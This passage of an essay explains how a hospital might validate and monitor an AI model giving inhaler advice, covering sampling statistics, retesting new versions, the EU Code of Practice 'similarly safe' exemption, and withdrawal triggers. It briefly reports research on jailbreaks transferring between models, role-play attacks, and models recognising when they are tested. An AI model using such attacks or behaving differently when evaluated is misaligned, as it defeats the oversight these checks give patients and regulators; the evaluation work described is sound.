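The other groups can add to this. Imagine 1,000 new groups from the same population as the first 150. About 80 would have a failure rate above 1%, and at most 0.99^300 = 4.9% of those, or about 4, would pass 300 cases. If the remaining 920 fail 0.1% of the time, 0.999^300 = 74% of them, or about 681, would pass. So among the groups that pass, the share with a rate above 1% is at most

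4 / (4 + 681) ≈ 0.6%.

At the upper end of the interval, with 136 bad groups in 1,000, the share is about 1%. A drawback of the test is that about 239 of the 920 good groups would show at least one failure and need more testing.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach, and here the two kinds of evidence reinforce each other. But they are not fully independent. If the same judge scored both sets of tests and misses a certain kind of bad advice, both sets of results will look better than they should.

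The second calculation's figure of 80 in 1,000, or 8%, comes from the groups the hospital had already tested. It applies to inhalers only if they are like a random draw from the same population of groups, and they may well not be. The hospital probably began with common, simple questions, and clinics may ask for the difficult ones later. If half of these later groups had failure rates above 1%, about 25 of 500 bad groups and 370 of 500 good ones would pass, and the risk after a clean test would be 6% instead of 0.6%. The 300 clean cases cannot show which figure is right. The hospital can get some evidence by taking the 150 groups in the order it tested them and predicting each from earlier groups only. If most of the misses are recent, 8% is too low.

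The hospital might then write:

> Version 4 of the assistant gives unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of inhaler questions from the clinic's adult patients. We tested a random sample of 300 questions and found no failures, which supports this claim with 95% confidence. If inhaler questions are like a random draw from the kinds of question we have tested, the chance that the rate is above 1% is about 0.6%. We have no evidence about children, or about people who keep rewording a question until the answer changes.

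One failure in the 300 would have raised the upper bound to about 1.6%. To bring the bound back below 1%, the hospital would need about 475 cases in total with no second failure, and it should have planned for that extension in advance. It must not discard the batch and try again, because an assistant with a 1% failure rate would produce at least one clean batch in ten attempts about 40% of the time.

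### A new version is another untested neighbour

Six months later the developer replaces version 4 with version 5. The questions are the same, but nobody has tested version 5 on them, so the hospital is again reasoning from a tested case to a similar one. Suppose each version fails on 30 of 3,000 test questions, but only 15 of those questions are the same for both. The failure rate is the same, but version 5 fails on 15 questions that version 4 answered safely. The hospital should run both versions several times on each question and report new failures separately from fixed ones. It should include questions that the developer has never seen.

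Some evidence suggests that similar models fail on similar cases. Saban predicted a model's weak groups of tasks from other models' results, with an AUC of 0.88 using only the most similar model and 0.84 using the five most similar. The five-model method reached AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 on six models with complete data, but was close to chance, at 0.51, on Yi-34B, an older open model with sparse data. The tasks included school mathematics and programming, so the failures were wrong answers, not unsafe ones. Saban also cites earlier work in which predictions from similar models became less accurate for stronger models, which is a problem for predicting how an upgrade will behave.

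*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026) covers 33 attacks on 20 open models. An attack that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if the two had similar internal activations on harmless prompts. To test whether this similarity was a cause, the researchers trained models to imitate others on harmless material only, and more attacks then transferred. Attacks that had the model play a character transferred far more often than attacks written in cipher.

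If version 5 learned partly by imitating version 4, the hospital should expect it to have some of the same weaknesses and rerun every known failure first. Shared failures do not justify assuming that version 5 will pass wherever version 4 did, just as they do not justify assuming that a prompt will pass because a neighbouring one did.

The hospital should also compare each new version with the last one it tested fully, not just with the one before. If each of ten updates raised the failure rate by 10%, a small retest after each update would probably miss the increase, but the tenth version would fail 2.6 times as often as the original.

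### The European rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out when a provider of one of the most advanced models may do less because the model resembles one that already counts as safe. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

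The comparison starts from a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

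A new model may then count as similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe it has risen.

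The provider must add a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

A provider that meets the conditions doesn't have to commission independent outside evaluations of that risk before release, give outside evaluators free access to assess it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the routine six-monthly updates of that report. It must still identify the risks, run the light benchmarks, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a justification for calling the model similar. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

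Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, uses Anthropic's models to explain the purpose. If Anthropic shows that Opus, its largest model, is safe and protects the smaller Sonnet and Haiku in similar ways, most of the work should go into Opus. Hugging Face's comment on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, also welcomed less duplicated work for derived models.

This reasoning is good for some risks. For example, a model that knows less about pathogens can give less help to someone who wants to make one. The reasoning is weaker for risks that depend on how a model tends to behave, such as misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations, where Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differed widely. The third condition would catch such a difference only if the provider knew about it. The chapter also doesn't require providers to check whether earlier models that met the conditions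 turned out to be as safe as their references, which would be the equivalent of a held-out group test. An older model can also serve as a reference without having completed the full assessment, although providers have until August 2027 to bring such models into line with the law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Critics mostly objected to the loss of outside checks. The third draft also allowed exemptions based on a company's own expertise. In its response to that draft, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) said such concessions would be unprecedented in the regulation of other technologies. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, pointed out that even syringes and boilers need outside assessment in the EU. They wanted an exemption only when a four-week search finds no qualified assessor.

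The final text is closer to their position than the draft was. Outside evaluation is now the default, and the exemption for internal expertise has gone. Two exemptions remain, one for similar models and one for providers that
search for an outside evaluator without success, for which the chapter gives a public call of 20 business days as an example. WITNESS's comparison with other industries is partly right. Medical regulators do accept less new data from a similar population, but the company has to persuade the regulator before it can sell the drug. Under the code, the provider judges the similarity itself, and so also determines whether an outsider will examine the model. An outside review of the similarity argument alone would answer much of the objection and cost far less than a full evaluation.

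The AI Office can now challenge a weak justification. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

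None of this settles the hospital's question, because a model can be similarly safe on the four risks that every signatory to the code must assess and still give worse advice about inhalers. Those risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation.

### What to log and when to retest

Once the assistant is in use, the hospital should record the model version, its instructions and tools, the whole conversation, the nearest tested questions and the failure rate predicted from them. It should also record what the assistant did, such as the prescription it ordered, not just a judge's opinion of it. For one class of attacks on AI agents, Saban found that the success rate according to a language model judge differed from the rate in real execution by 73 to 100 percentage points.

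Complaints are a poor measure of failure because a patient who receives wrong advice may not know it, so a pharmacist should read a random sample of answers. With 200 inhaler answers a month and a true failure rate of 1%, the pharmacist should expect two failures. Seven or more would occur by chance in only 0.4% of months, and at least once in about 5% of years, so seven is a reasonable trigger for withdrawing the verdict. However, if the true rate were 3%, the monthly count would reach seven only about 40% of the time. Because this trigger is slow, the hospital should also add up the counts over several months. A single death or serious injury should suspend the assistant for those questions at once, whatever the count.

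An ordinary failure in a group that the hospital tested directly mainly affects that group. Some surprises also count against the similarity measure:

- Questions that the measure scored as safest fail as often as the ones it scored as riskiest.
- Several failures share a cause that the measure ignores, such as which inhaler the patient owns.
- Too many of the groups added by similarity turn out to be bad. If the hospital adds 40 groups after tests like the one for inhalers, and the 0.6% figure is right, two or more with failure rates above 1% would occur only about 2% of the time.

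In any of these cases, the hospital has to reconsider every verdict that relied on the measure, including those for groups with no reported failures. It can do this quickly only if it has kept a list of those verdicts. A growing share of questions with no close tested neighbour shows that patients are increasingly asking about cases the measure can't cover, but it doesn't show that the measure is wrong.

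Samwald and colleagues list events that should make a provider revisit its own justification, and most of them apply to a hospital too. They include further training, new tools, more computing time per answer, new uses, serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one, and discoveries that undermine the original tests, such as evidence that the model recognises when it is being tested. The provider must finish the new assessment before releasing any deliberate change to the model. The hospital could ask for the same in its contract, along with advance notice of each new version and the right to keep the old one until retesting is finished. It should also set an expiry date for its verdict, perhaps six months ahead, in case a change goes unnoticed.

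The hospital also has to be able to act on a withdrawal. If the asthma clinic has closed its telephone line because the assistant answers patients' questions, switching the assistant off leaves them with nobody to ask, so managers will be reluctant to do it. Keeping a pharmacist available costs money, but without one the hospital is unlikely to enforce the withdrawal conditions.
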